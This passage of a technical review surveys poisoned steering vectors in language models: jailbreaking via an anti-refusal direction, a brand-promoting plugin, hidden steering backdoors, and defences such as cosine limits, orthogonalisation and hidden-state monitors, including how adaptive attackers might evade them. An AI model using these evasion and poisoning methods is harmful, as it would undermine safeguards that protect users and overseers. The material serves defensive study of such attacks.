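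$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{b}_2 + \dots + \lambda_k\mathbf{b}_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $k$ directions at right angles to one another, and the directions inside it control refusal. The control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

Suppose a cone has four such directions, reversed so that adding any of them weakens refusal. Suppose also that the defender's $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ lies exactly in the middle, at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and that a poisoned vector lies along the first direction, $(1,0,0,0)$. The cosine similarity is 0.5, so a threshold would catch the vector. If the defender cleans it instead, the result is

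$$\left(\tfrac34,\,-\tfrac14,\,-\tfrac14,\,-\tfrac14\right),$$

which has 0.87 of the original length. This vector still weakens refusal along the first direction but strengthens it along the other three. If the four effects simply add up, they cancel and the vector is harmless. If weakening one direction is enough to make the model comply, the poison still works.

Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence that the effects don't simply cancel. They searched for directions that are strictly independent, meaning that erasing one from the activations does not change how strongly the others appear in any layer. They found several, and erasing any one of them made harmful requests succeed more often than erasing a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more together weakened refusal more than erasing the usual refusal direction did.

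They also showed that directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. When they erased a direction at right angles to the usual refusal direction, the refusal direction still became weaker in later layers. This supports Li and colleagues' second explanation. Orthogonalisation ensures only that the vector has no component along $\mathbf{r}$ at the layer where the user adds it, and later layers can still turn the rest of the vector into a change in refusal.

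An attacker who poisons texts would also have to reach such a direction by changing words. Wollschläger and colleagues found that altered prompts could suppress one of the independent directions, and 36% of these prompts jailbroke the model. So changing the text can affect the direction, but this doesn't show that an attacker could build a poisoned dataset that way, because that would require shifting the average of many texts.

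Other results give more support to removing a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports typical cosine similarities of only 0.4–0.6 between the directions for its 11 kinds of refusal. Yet erasing the safety direction alone made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. The remaining refusals were mainly for other reasons, and the models still declined 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. For poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the safety direction may therefore be the most important one to remove.

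Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation of why one direction works so well in some models. He subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the activation on each of 60 harmful ones, and measured how spread out the differences were with the stable rank,

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $M$ is a table with one difference per row. The numerator is the total squared length of the differences, and the denominator is the part of that total along the direction where it is largest. The stable rank is 1 if every harmful prompt moves the activation along the same line, and could reach 60 if the differences were spread evenly. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, it was between about 1 and 3.

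Labunets traces this concentration to the repetitive openings of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", in the training data. He trained versions of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. He compared the versions when each refused about 60% of the time. More varied openings spread refusal over more directions, so erasing the usual refusal direction removed fewer refusals. All these results come from one very small model, and he doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

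Varied refusal training should make a model harder to jailbreak with one direction, but it may also mean that subtracting one direction from a poisoned steering vector to clean it removes less of the danger.

These findings can be reconciled because Labunets measures where the activations of harmful prompts usually lie, while Wollschläger and colleagues measure which changes to the activations would alter the model's behaviour. Refusal can normally lie along one main direction even if other directions can also switch it off. *Minionese* summarises a related result from Zhao and colleagues, that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful internally when it no longer refuses.

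A defender could also subtract several directions at once. If $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_k$ are at right angles to one another and have length 1, the cleaned vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{def}} = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}_i)\,\mathbf{b}_i.$$

Removing five directions out of 4,096 would barely change a vector unrelated to refusal, since it shortens a random vector by about 0.06%. Neither Aidakhmetov nor Li and their colleagues tried this. It would protect only against directions that the defender has found, and Wollschläger and colleagues say they may have missed others.

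### Poison with another aim

The anti-refusal direction is of little use against poison unrelated to refusal. Aidakhmetov and colleagues targeted only refusal. The power-seeking and incorrigibility pairs that Anderson and colleagues injected could change a model's behaviour without making it answer any additional harmful requests.

A defender could instead compute a direction for each behaviour they fear and subtract that from the vector. This works best when the feared behaviour is unrelated to the advertised one, as with refusal and writing in lowercase. Coordination and power-seeking have a cosine similarity of 0.80, so subtracting the power-seeking component from an unpoisoned coordination vector would leave only 0.6 of its length, and probably much less of its effect. The user would have to either accept some power-seeking or use a vector that barely works.

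Checking a vector also requires knowing what to look for. An attacker could have many aims, and the damage may extend beyond the behaviour they steered. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links steering to emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

### Looking inside the vector

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to finding everything a vector does without the defender having to guess in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that breaks an activation down into a small number of "features", many of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. A defender might hope to feed it the lowercase vector and find one feature for lowercase and a suspicious one related to refusal.

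Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that decomposing a steering vector directly with a sparse autoencoder is misleading because the result mostly reflects the autoencoder's built-in offsets. When they decomposed a corrigibility vector and a vector of zeros, four of the five strongest features were the same, and the strongest had a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros.

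This happens because the autoencoder learned from whole activations, which are much longer than steering vectors. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because activations also contain large components that are present regardless of the text, and the autoencoder's offsets cancel them. A difference of means has already lost these components in the subtraction, so the offsets have nothing to cancel.

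The second problem, which is worse for someone looking for poison, is that an autoencoder of this kind can show only that a feature is present, never that a vector suppresses it. In the corrigibility data, 51% of the active features were stronger on the negative texts, so the steering vector should push against them, but the autoencoder gives them a value of zero. It can even show an unrelated feature as present because that feature happens to point in the opposite direction. A vector may jailbreak a model mainly by suppressing features connected with refusal, and the method can't show that suppression.

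Mayne and colleagues propose running the autoencoder separately on the activations of the positive and negative texts, then subtracting the results. This avoids both problems but introduces two sets of reconstruction errors. It requires the texts as well as the vector, but the bundles that Aidakhmetov and colleagues consider contain both. Mayne and colleagues used the same model and layer as the Gemma half of the poisoning study, Gemma 2 2B at layer 14, so a test would be fairly easy to set up.

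Later work has made it easier to know which features to look for. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared how often each feature is active when a model refuses a harmful request and when it answers a harmless one. It found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and others specific to a topic or style. Adding the average direction of ten such features made the models refuse more.

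A defender could measure a vector's overlap with these feature directions without running the autoencoder on the vector, and would then see negative overlaps. This would extend the cosine check from one direction to many, but the work on refusal features did not include poisoned vectors. The method also requires a suitable autoencoder. The researchers found none for the exact version of Qwen they used, so they left that model out of this part of the study.

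### Testing the steered model on harmful prompts

The most direct check is to steer the model with the vector and see whether it answers requests it should refuse. Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend this for any shared vector. This check does not depend on finding the right direction, so it can catch damage that orthogonalisation leaves behind. It is also the best way to test whether cleaning a vector has worked.

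Testing each vector on a small set of harmful prompts would have caught most of the poisoned ones in the study. Suppose a clean vector has an attack success rate of 0.04, like the one for lowercase on Llama, and a poisoned vector has a rate of 0.20, the lowest for any poisoned vector in the study. If the user tries 20 harmful prompts and rejects any vector with which the model answers three or more, the test rejects the poisoned vector about 79% of the time and the clean one about 4%. With 100 prompts and a limit of ten answers, the chance of accepting the poisoned vector and the chance of rejecting the clean one both fall below 1%.

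But the right limit depends on the model and the vector. Some of the clean vectors had rates above 0.04, and one with a rate of 0.10 would fail the larger test more than half the time. So the user should also run the same prompts without steering and look at the difference. A vector that fails this comparison is a bad choice even if nobody has tampered with it.

Tests of a finished vector should include jailbreak templates as well as plain harmful requests. For Qwen 14B, Li and colleagues measured an average change of 3.3 percentage points with plain requests and 20.6 with prefix injection, so testing with plain requests alone would have shown about a sixth of the effect. Tests should also use the steering strength and software settings that the user intends to deploy.

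The results also depend on how the tester counts incoherent answers, which become more common as the strength rises. Aidakhmetov and colleagues counted them as safe, while Li and colleagues excluded them. If half the answers are incoherent, the first method can make a vector look twice as safe as the second does. Reporting incoherent answers separately avoids the problem.

A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so an attacker has no obvious way to make it act only when a secret trigger phrase appears, as a backdoor in a model's weights can. But its effect can vary by topic. An attacker might try to weaken refusals only for questions about one class of weapon, and a general set of 100 prompts may contain one such question or none. A tester can reduce the risk of missing such an attack by including several prompts for each kind of harm and checking the results for each kind separately.

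## Audits of steering software and defences at run time

Checking a finished vector helps only if the software then applies that same vector and does nothing else to the model. Today's steering software guarantees neither. In 2026, *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* audited eight steering libraries and found none that verified where a file came from or monitored what steering did to the activations. The same paper proposes a run-time defence but gives very little detail about it. A second run-time defence has published results, but against a different kind of attack.

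### How people share steering vectors

llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, calls steering vectors "control vectors". A user can apply a downloaded one by adding a single option to the command, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out. A guide in the project's code, llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*, covers making new ones. A later update added control vectors to the models that still lacked them, according to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*.

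Many ready-made vectors are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Two other projects build on one collection there, made for creative writing. *gemma 3 control vectors* adapts the collection's method to Google's Gemma 3 models, and its page lists 308 downloads in a month. *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2* gives instructions for downloading the original collection and loading it into a different program. Anyone who follows them has to trust both the person who made the vectors and the person who wrote the loader.

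Other people make their own vectors with Python libraries. repeng is advertised as training a vector in under a minute, and it can export the vector for llama.cpp. The steering-vectors library applies vectors through hooks, functions that run during a model's computation and can change its activations. The company Goodfire also offers a commercial service, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe the whole ecosystem as small compared with model sharing.

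Real files can be harder to check than the single vectors in the experiments. The Gemma 3 file contains about 177,000 numbers, and an activation in the largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 entries, so the file must hold vectors for more than 30 layers. A defender would have to compare each one with the anti-refusal direction at its own layer and add up the pushes:

$$\text{total push} \approx \alpha\sum_{\ell}\mathbf{v}_\ell\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$$

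If 30 vectors of length 1 each had a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the anti-refusal direction, a check that rejects similarities above 0.10 would accept all of them. Added together at a strength of 1, they would still push the model 1.5 units in that direction. That is about three times the push from one vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.48, the value for the poisoned lowercase vector. This calculation ignores what later layers do to each addition.

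The sign of the strength matters too. One example in steering-vectors' *Basic usage* sets the strength to −1, which reverses the vector. A vector that makes a model refuse more at a strength of 1 will probably make it refuse less at −1, so a user who might reverse a vector should test it with both signs.

No public report appears to describe a poisoned steering vector in real use. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a well-made poisoned vector works as advertised and steering software keeps no record that would expose it. The nearest case involves ordinary software. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 supply-chain incident at LiteLLM, a library for calling language models.

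### What the audit found

None of the eight libraries checked a digital signature or a hash. All let a plugin (an add-on that steers the model) read and change the activations at any layer, with no limit on the size of the change. None verified the uploader's identity, filtered inputs and outputs, or monitored perplexity. The libraries differed in whether loading a file could run code and whether a plugin could reach the user's other files.

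| Library | File format | Loading can run code | Access to files |
|---|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | pickle (.pt) | Yes | Yes |
| pyreft | pickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and .pt | No | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |
| llama.cpp | GGUF | No | No |

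Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and a malicious pickle file can run a program when someone opens it. GGUF and JSON files hold only data.

The count of four libraries that can run code is approximate. The paper attributes the problem to pickle, but it counts EasySteer as unsafe while listing only data formats for it. It counts rotalabs-steer as safe even though that library uses .pt files, which normally use pickle. Recent versions of PyTorch, the library that reads .pt files, block arbitrary code by default, so the risk depends on the PyTorch version and how the steering library calls it. The paper doesn't report which versions it audited or how it tested them.

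It also concludes that perplexity checks and content filters "fail" across all eight libraries. The audit shows only that the libraries don't have them, not whether they would work.

### What the missing controls would stop

A signature shows who published a file. It would stop an attacker from replacing a trusted publisher's vector with a poisoned one, unless the attacker had the publisher's signing key. It would not protect against a malicious publisher, or against an honest one who unknowingly computed a vector from poisoned texts.

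A hash protects less, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash printed next to it. The repeng package is a typical case. PyPI, the main site for Python packages, lists hashes for version 0.4.0, so users can confirm that their download is intact. But PyPI has no provenance record showing how that version was built and published. The hashes also cover only the library, not the vectors people make with it.

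A format that holds only numbers keeps out hidden code, but the poisoned lowercase vector would be just as dangerous in a GGUF file as in a pickle file. A second benefit of such a format is that an attacker who wants a plain vector to act only on certain prompts needs code somewhere else.

That code could be in the model's own files. Many models on Hugging Face come with custom Python code, which runs if the user turns on an option called "trust remote code". Briglia and colleagues point out that widely used models from Microsoft and Salesforce need this option, so needing it is weak evidence that a model is malicious.

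Reading the code is unlikely to help much either. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners the code of two models, each in a clean version and a version with a hidden steering mechanism. The mechanism made up about 1–1.5% of the altered files. The participants had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, and none raised a security concern. Eight preferred the altered version of one model, and ten preferred the altered version of the other. The researchers then told them there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes to look for it. One participant found it, in one of the two models. Five minutes is short and 14 people is a small sample, but the task was easier than a real audit because the participants already had the right files.

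Tighter permissions would limit other kinds of damage. A plugin without file access can't read a user's documents or replace a vector that has already passed a check. If the software allows a plugin to change only one layer, the defender has only one vector to inspect. A limit on the size of the change would stop a vector that overwhelms the model, but the limit has to allow clean vectors, and most of the poisoned vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues made were about the same length.

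Monitoring perplexity would catch steering that turns the output into nonsense. It would probably miss the poisoned vectors, since outputs steered with them had normal perplexity on harmless prompts.

### A plugin that does what it advertises

A plugin built for the audit shows what the missing controls allow. It made models refuse harmful requests more often, as advertised, but also promoted a chosen brand in answers to shopping questions. The audit tested it on five models with six brands and compared it with a plugin that only strengthened refusals.

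The two plugins had identical refusal rates on every model, between 96% and 100%, compared with 16% to 96% without a plugin. A user who tested only the advertised function would therefore have no reason to suspect the malicious version. They might prefer it to other safety plugins, because it refused more harmful requests than two published refusal methods.

The plugins differed in the shopping answers, where the chosen brand appeared in 32% of answers with the honest plugin and 82% with the malicious one, averaged over all 30 combinations of model and brand. The published percentages suggest that each figure comes from only 45 questions, but a gap of 50 points is far too large to be due to chance.

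A safety test that relies mainly on harmful prompts would catch a vector that weakens refusals, but this plugin passes because it makes the model refuse, as advertised. The user would also have to run ordinary questions from the intended application with and without the plugin, and check the answers for changes that the plugin's description doesn't mention.

Orthogonalisation could make the plugin worse by removing its safety function while leaving the advertising. The plugin's refusal vector is the anti-refusal direction with its sign reversed, so subtracting the component along that direction would remove nearly all of it. Most of the brand vector would probably remain.

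### The Scrubbing defence

The same paper proposes a run-time defence called Scrubbing. It is supposed to suppress anomalous changes to the activations and "orthogonalize" their path from layer to layer, without retraining the model or using a blacklist. The paper reports that Scrubbing reduced attack success by 80% "under the evaluated configuration".

The paper gives no procedure or results table to support this figure. Its chapter "Design of IDH and Scrubbing" explains only IDH, the plugin. The paper doesn't specify how Scrubbing decides that a change is anomalous, which models it was tested on, or whether the plugin still strengthened refusals after Scrubbing.

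The 80% reduction in attack success could apply to all mentions of the brand or only to the increase that the plugin caused. Attack success here means the share of shopping answers that mention the brand, and models mention well-known brands even without steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, Coca-Cola appeared in 26.7% of answers without a plugin and 97.8% with the malicious one. If the 80% applies to all mentions, Scrubbing would lower the share to about 20%, which is less than without a plugin. The same is true for five of the six brands on every model. In that case, Scrubbing would suppress ordinary mentions of the brand as well as the advertising. If the 80% applies only to the increase, Coca-Cola would still appear in about 41% of answers.

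Any defence of this kind also has to distinguish poisoned steering vectors from legitimate ones, which change the activations too. A method that suppresses every unusual change would disable the feature that the user installed. Until someone publishes the procedure and tests it on legitimate vectors, there is little reason to rely on the 80% figure.

### Monitoring hidden states

Briglia and colleagues provide much better evidence for run-time monitoring. They studied vision-language models, which process images and text. Their attacker hides a steering vector in the model's code, with a small mechanism that adds it to the activations only when a trigger appears in the prompt. For example, the word "image" could make the model refuse a harmless question.

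Their detector measures how much the activations (also called hidden states) change from one layer to the next. If $\boldsymbol{\phi}_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the detector records

$$\left[\cos(\boldsymbol{\phi}_0,\boldsymbol{\phi}_1),\ \cos(\boldsymbol{\phi}_1,\boldsymbol{\phi}_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(\boldsymbol{\phi}_{L-1},\boldsymbol{\phi}_L)\right].$$

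Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so a vector added at one layer can leave a visible break in the sequence of activations across layers. The researchers trained an isolation forest on sequences from clean prompts. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. They used other clean prompts to set the alarm threshold.

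They tested the detector on Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, and on BLIP, which finds images that match a description.

| | Qwen3-VL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts detected | 500 of 500 | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) |
| False alarms on clean prompts | 2.6% | 9.93% |
| Trigger ranked as the main cause | 499 of 500 | 1,410 of 1,500 |
| Alarm stopped when that word was removed or corrected | 491 of 500 | 1,318 of 1,500 |

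The last two rows matter in practice because most alarms would be false if triggers were rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, the Qwen3-VL detector would raise about 26 false alarms for every real one. An investigator would need to see the same word in many flagged prompts to recognise it as a trigger.

Part of the signal could also come from the trigger itself. The false-alarm rate for Qwen3-VL comes from prompts without the trigger word, so it doesn't show how the detector would respond to that word in an unmodified model. This may matter more for BLIP, where the trigger was a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter, which could be unusual input for a model even without steering.

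Briglia and colleagues also expect that an attacker who knew about the detector could weaken the signal, for instance by spreading the change over several layers, but they did not test this.

The detector may not work on a steering vector that a user deliberately applies. A hidden trigger affects only some prompts, so the defender can learn what normal activations look like from the rest. A user's steering vector normally affects every prompt. If the defender trains the detector on the model without steering, it may also flag unpoisoned vectors.

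A short calculation shows why the detector would struggle to tell an honest vector from a poisoned one. Suppose the software adds a vector $\mathbf{s}$ at layer $i$, at a right angle to the activations on both sides of that layer and $k$ times as long as $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$. Then

$$\cos(\boldsymbol{\phi}_{i-1},\ \boldsymbol{\phi}_i+\mathbf{s}) = \frac{\cos(\boldsymbol{\phi}_{i-1},\boldsymbol{\phi}_i)}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

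With $k = 0.5$, the cosine similarity falls by about 11%. This drop depends on the length of $\mathbf{s}$ but not on its direction. Under these assumptions, a clean lowercase vector and a poisoned one of the same length would cause the same drop at that layer. The detector could separate them only if their effects differed enough in later layers, and nobody appears to have tested this with poisoned steering vectors.

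## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

Only one published experiment seems to have tested a steering-vector defence against an attacker trying to evade it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues repeated their attack on Llama's lowercase vector while capping the vector's cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction, and the jailbreak almost disappeared. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single vector, and the attacker still relied on the one direction the defender was measuring. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable test of text screening, robust averaging, orthogonalisation or run-time monitoring.

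### Why fixed poison can flatter a defence

Most tests of a defence use fixed poison, meaning poison made without the defence in mind. If that poison has an obvious feature, a defence that looks for it will score well, even if an attacker could easily have avoided that feature.

In data sanitisation, a defender removes unusual-looking examples before training a classifier. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried existing poisoning attacks against five such filters, and the filters stopped all of them. They then designed new attacks to get past the same filters. Poison amounting to only 3% of the data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

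Some of the filters removed isolated points but missed poisoned points that were close together. Others removed points far from their class average but missed poisoned points just inside the cut-off. Koh and colleagues conclude that a defence tested only on basic attacks may give a false sense of security.

Their attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. Real attackers may know less, but the assumption is fairly realistic for steering because the models, the software and many of the prompts are public. For example, Aidakhmetov and colleagues computed the anti-refusal direction from prompts that Arditi and colleagues had already released. If a defender uses those prompts, an attacker can compute the same direction.

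*CounterSteer* (2026) sets out a good way to vary what the attacker knows, although it addresses a different problem from poisoned vectors. It uses steering to stop an AI agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The weakest attacker can only send inputs to the defended system and look at the outputs. A stronger one rebuilds the defence from the published method. The strongest receives the exact vector and steering strength in use. If only the strongest attacker succeeds, the defence depends partly on keeping the vector and strength secret.

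In a test of a cosine limit, the strongest attacker would know the defender's anti-refusal direction and threshold. They would also need the freedom to weaken refusals in some other way, since knowing about the check helps little if their only method produces vectors that fail it. The test should measure how often the steered model answers harmful requests, because a vector that passes the check but no longer weakens refusals is a success for the defender.

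### The cosine-limit test

The defender in this test rejects any vector whose cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction exceeds a limit. The attacker knows the direction and the limit, and must keep the similarity within it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried limits of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 on the lowercase vector for Llama-3.1-8B, with three runs at each limit and a steering strength of 2. The direction has the opposite sign in the appendix that describes the test, but in the table below a positive value still means that the vector pushes against refusal.

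| Vector | Cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Poisoned, no limit | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Poisoned, limit 0.10 | At most 0.10 | 0.057 |
| Poisoned, limit 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.083 |

To summarise the results, they computed a bypass fraction, the share of the added attack success that survives the limit:

$$B = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{limited}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{unlimited}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

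For the limit of 0.10 this gives

$$B = \frac{0.057 - 0.043}{0.55 - 0.043} \approx 0.03.$$

The attacker kept about 3% of the gain. At a limit of 0.30 the attacker kept 8%, and no more than 9% at any limit. The 3% may be noise, because a difference of 0.014 is only about four answers in 300.

With the limit at 0.10, the attacker could still make a vector that reliably produced the advertised lowercase text, but it was only a weak jailbreak. Attribute compliance was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the clean vector and 0.91 for the poisoned vector without a limit.

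Aidakhmetov and colleagues argue that the limit removes the harmful signal itself. In their view, the attack works by turning the vector towards the anti-refusal direction, and the part of the vector that produces lowercase does not jailbreak the model on its own. The results fit this explanation well, because attack success would probably have stayed higher under the limit if small edits to the texts had also weakened refusals in some other way.

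### What the test leaves open

Under the loosest limit, the attacker was allowed a cosine similarity of 0.30 but reached only 0.21. Without a limit, about 120 small word changes had raised the similarity from 0.007 to 0.48, so poisoned datasets with values close to 0.30 almost certainly exist. The limited attack did not find them, and a better attack might have succeeded more often.

A limit of 0.30 would also let through some of the fixed poison. In one of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the poisoned vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, but attack success still rose by at least 19 percentage points, as it did in every combination. On the lowercase vector, a similarity of 0.21 raised attack success by only four points, so a similarity that is nearly harmless for one vector can be dangerous for another.

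The limit of 0.10 has better support. It is about as strict as a defender could make it without rejecting some of the study's clean vectors, and it leaves an attacker little room to do better along the anti-refusal direction.

However, it leaves plenty of room in other directions. Suppose a vector has length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the clean lowercase vector and one of 0.10 with the anti-refusal direction, and that these two directions are at right angles. The rest of the vector has length

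$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2} \approx 0.42.$$

This is nearly as long as the component of length 0.48 that did the damage in the original attack, and the cosine check does not restrict it. It could do similar damage if other directions also weaken refusal and an attacker can reach them by changing words.

Directions other than the refusal direction seem to affect attack success. Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from unpoisoned vectors, which kept most of their effect on attack success even though they would then have passed any limit on cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

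In the limited attack, the attacker did not look for such directions. They knew the defence but still tried to get as close to the anti-refusal direction as the limit allowed. A harder test would let the attacker aim directly for harmful answers and include some directions that the defender had not measured.

The test also used a fixed steering strength and only plain harmful requests. Judging by Li and colleagues' results, jailbreak templates might make the limited vector noticeably more dangerous. A real attacker might also recommend a higher steering strength, which a cosine limit does not restrict.

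Aidakhmetov and colleagues chose the Llama attribute on which their attack had worked best without a limit. That is a reasonable place to start, but another attribute's vector may be easier to poison when the attack is limited.

They also conclude that a cosine limit and orthogonalisation are "jointly robust" to the adaptive attacker in this case. The experiment supports this claim only for the limit. An attacker who expects orthogonalisation faces a different problem. The defender will remove the component along the anti-refusal direction however large it is, so the attacker needs the rest of the vector to weaken refusals. Some of the fixed poison partly survived orthogonalisation even though nobody had designed it to.

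Finally, an attacker may want something other than harmful answers. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* compared its malicious plugin with simpler ones, including a plain vector computed from contrastive texts to promote a brand. The paper doesn't name the model or brand used in this comparison, but the figures for the full plugin match those it gives for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.2-3B. If that is the right match, the plain vector raised the share of shopping answers that mentioned the brand from 38% to 89%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 74% to 64%. The paper doesn't report the vector's cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction. Even if a strict limit on this similarity rejected the vector, it would do so because of the side effect on refusals, which another advertising vector might not have.

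### Running the text screen before the defender does

Aidakhmetov and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker could get around text screening. Anyone can ask a language model to look for harmful or tampered texts, so an attacker can run the same screen as the defender, drop whatever it flags and poison the remaining texts again. They say screening would therefore add slightly to the attacker's work but would not stop the attack.

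Their results on fixed poison make the argument convincing for this screen. In each of the eight combinations, the auditor flagged between 0% and 4.2% of the poisoned texts. In at least one, therefore, all three poisoned datasets passed without a flag, and the vectors still raised attack success by at least 19 points. An attacker who made several datasets and released only one that passed would not need to change the attack.

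This screen is easy to evade because the poison can work without the words that the screen checks for. The cosine limit was harder to evade because it blocked what made the vector harmful.

A text screen could use the same principle. Comparing the two texts of each pair would force the attacker to make matching edits, which should have less effect on the vector. A screen for unnatural word choices would restrict which substitutions the attacker can use. Like the cosine test, an experiment on either screen should measure how much of the jailbreak survives as the screen gets stricter. It should also count the honest datasets that the stricter screen rejects.

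Keeping the screen secret might help a little, because an attacker who doesn't know which model or instructions the defender uses can't be sure that a dataset will pass. But an attacker could test the dataset on several models beforehand, and a public platform that gives uploaders a reason for each rejection would soon reveal how its screen works.

### Robust averaging and the lessons of distributed learning

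No published attack appears to be designed to defeat a robust average of steering data. The nearest evidence is an accidental failure. Anderson and colleagues found that the Lee-Valiant estimator turned a wealth-seeking vector towards power-seeking.

Researchers have tested robust averages much harder in distributed learning, where many computers train copies of a model and a server averages the results. If an attacker controls some of the computers, the server can replace the plain average with a robust one. One method, the trimmed mean, discards values far from the median for each parameter separately, much like coordinate-wise pruning. Another, Krum, keeps only the set of parameters closest to its neighbours. Bulyan combines these two methods.

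*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that all three methods relied on the false assumption that an attacker would need to make large changes to at least some parameters. The paper's attack made small changes to many parameters, all within the normal variation between honest computers. With 20% of the computers corrupt, it cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. It could also insert backdoors, which make a model misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen, without hurting the model's accuracy on other inputs.

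Their attacker did not need to see the data on the honest computers. It also did not need to know which of the three defences the server used, because the same altered parameters got past all of them. So an attacker can sometimes defeat a whole family of defences by finding the assumption they share.

Most of the robust estimators that Anderson and colleagues tried also rely on corrupt data being unusual in some way. Coordinate-wise pruning is similarly weak against small shifts spread over many coordinates.

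One of the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated is even closer to steering. It measures how far each point lies from its class average, but only along the line between the two class averages, which in steering is the difference of means. As long as most of the data is clean, this line stays close to the clean steering vector, which for lowercase is almost at a right angle to the anti-refusal direction. Shifting texts towards the anti-refusal direction would therefore barely change the distance that the filter measures.

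The comparison with this older work also has limits, some of which favour the defender. An attacker in distributed learning can send the server any numbers, but someone who poisons contrastive pairs has to find readable texts that produce the right activations, and such texts may not exist. Distributed training also repeats the averaging many times, so small shifts can build up, whereas a steering vector comes from a single average.

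A small share of the data also has less influence on an average than it can have on a classifier. Suppose the attacker replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the texts on each side, and that no replacement may lie farther than $R$ from the clean average, because the defender would remove it. If clean texts remain in the rest of the data, the steering vector can move by at most about

$$2\varepsilon R.$$

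To turn the lowercase vector as far as the published attack did, an attacker has to move it by about half its length. If $R$ is twice the vector's length, this means poisoning 100 of the 800 pairs ($\varepsilon = 0.125$). That is about four times the 3% that was enough to ruin Koh and colleagues' spam classifier. The true $R$ for steering data could be quite different, and a larger $R$ would make the attack easier.

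The defender is worse off in other respects. A steering dataset may have only 20 pairs, so the defender has little clean data for learning what normal variation looks like. The distributed defences assume that most of the computers are honest, but whoever supplies the pairs may control all of them. The damage may also be harder to see. A server can detect a collapse in its model's accuracy, but a poisoned lowercase vector works well when a user tries it on harmless prompts.

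A proper test of robust averaging would give the attacker control of a fixed share of the pairs, perhaps 10% or 20%, and full knowledge of the estimator and its settings. It would then compare how well the attack works against the plain average and the robust one.

In the older fields, work on defences continued after these attacks. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) accepts that filters fail when poison lies close to clean data, and lists defences that change the training instead, such as combining the predictions of several models or limiting the influence of each example's gradient. Combining models has a rough counterpart in steering, since a defender can compute vectors from separate groups of pairs and compare them, but this helps only if some of the groups are clean. Limiting gradients has no counterpart, because computing a difference of means involves no training. In distributed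 learning, *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) describes an arms race in which new attacks soon evade each new defence.

Steering research has barely started on this cycle. The table lists the main technical defences and the kinds of attack each has faced.

| Defence | Tested on fixed poison? | Tested on adaptive poison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that screens the texts | Yes | No | Flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts; an attacker could probably replace them |
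| Comparing the two texts of each pair | No | No | Unknown |
| Lee-Valiant averaging | Only on injected pairs | No | Usually undid most of the damage, but was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the advertised one |
| Limit on cosine similarity | Yes | Yes, on one vector | A threshold just above 0.10 would probably have separated clean from poisoned vectors; the adaptive attacker kept at most 9% of the added attack success |
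| Orthogonalisation | Yes | No | Closed about 82% of the gap in attack success on average |
| Trying the steered model on harmful prompts | Yes | No | Every poisoned combination gave clearly more harmful answers than its clean vector |
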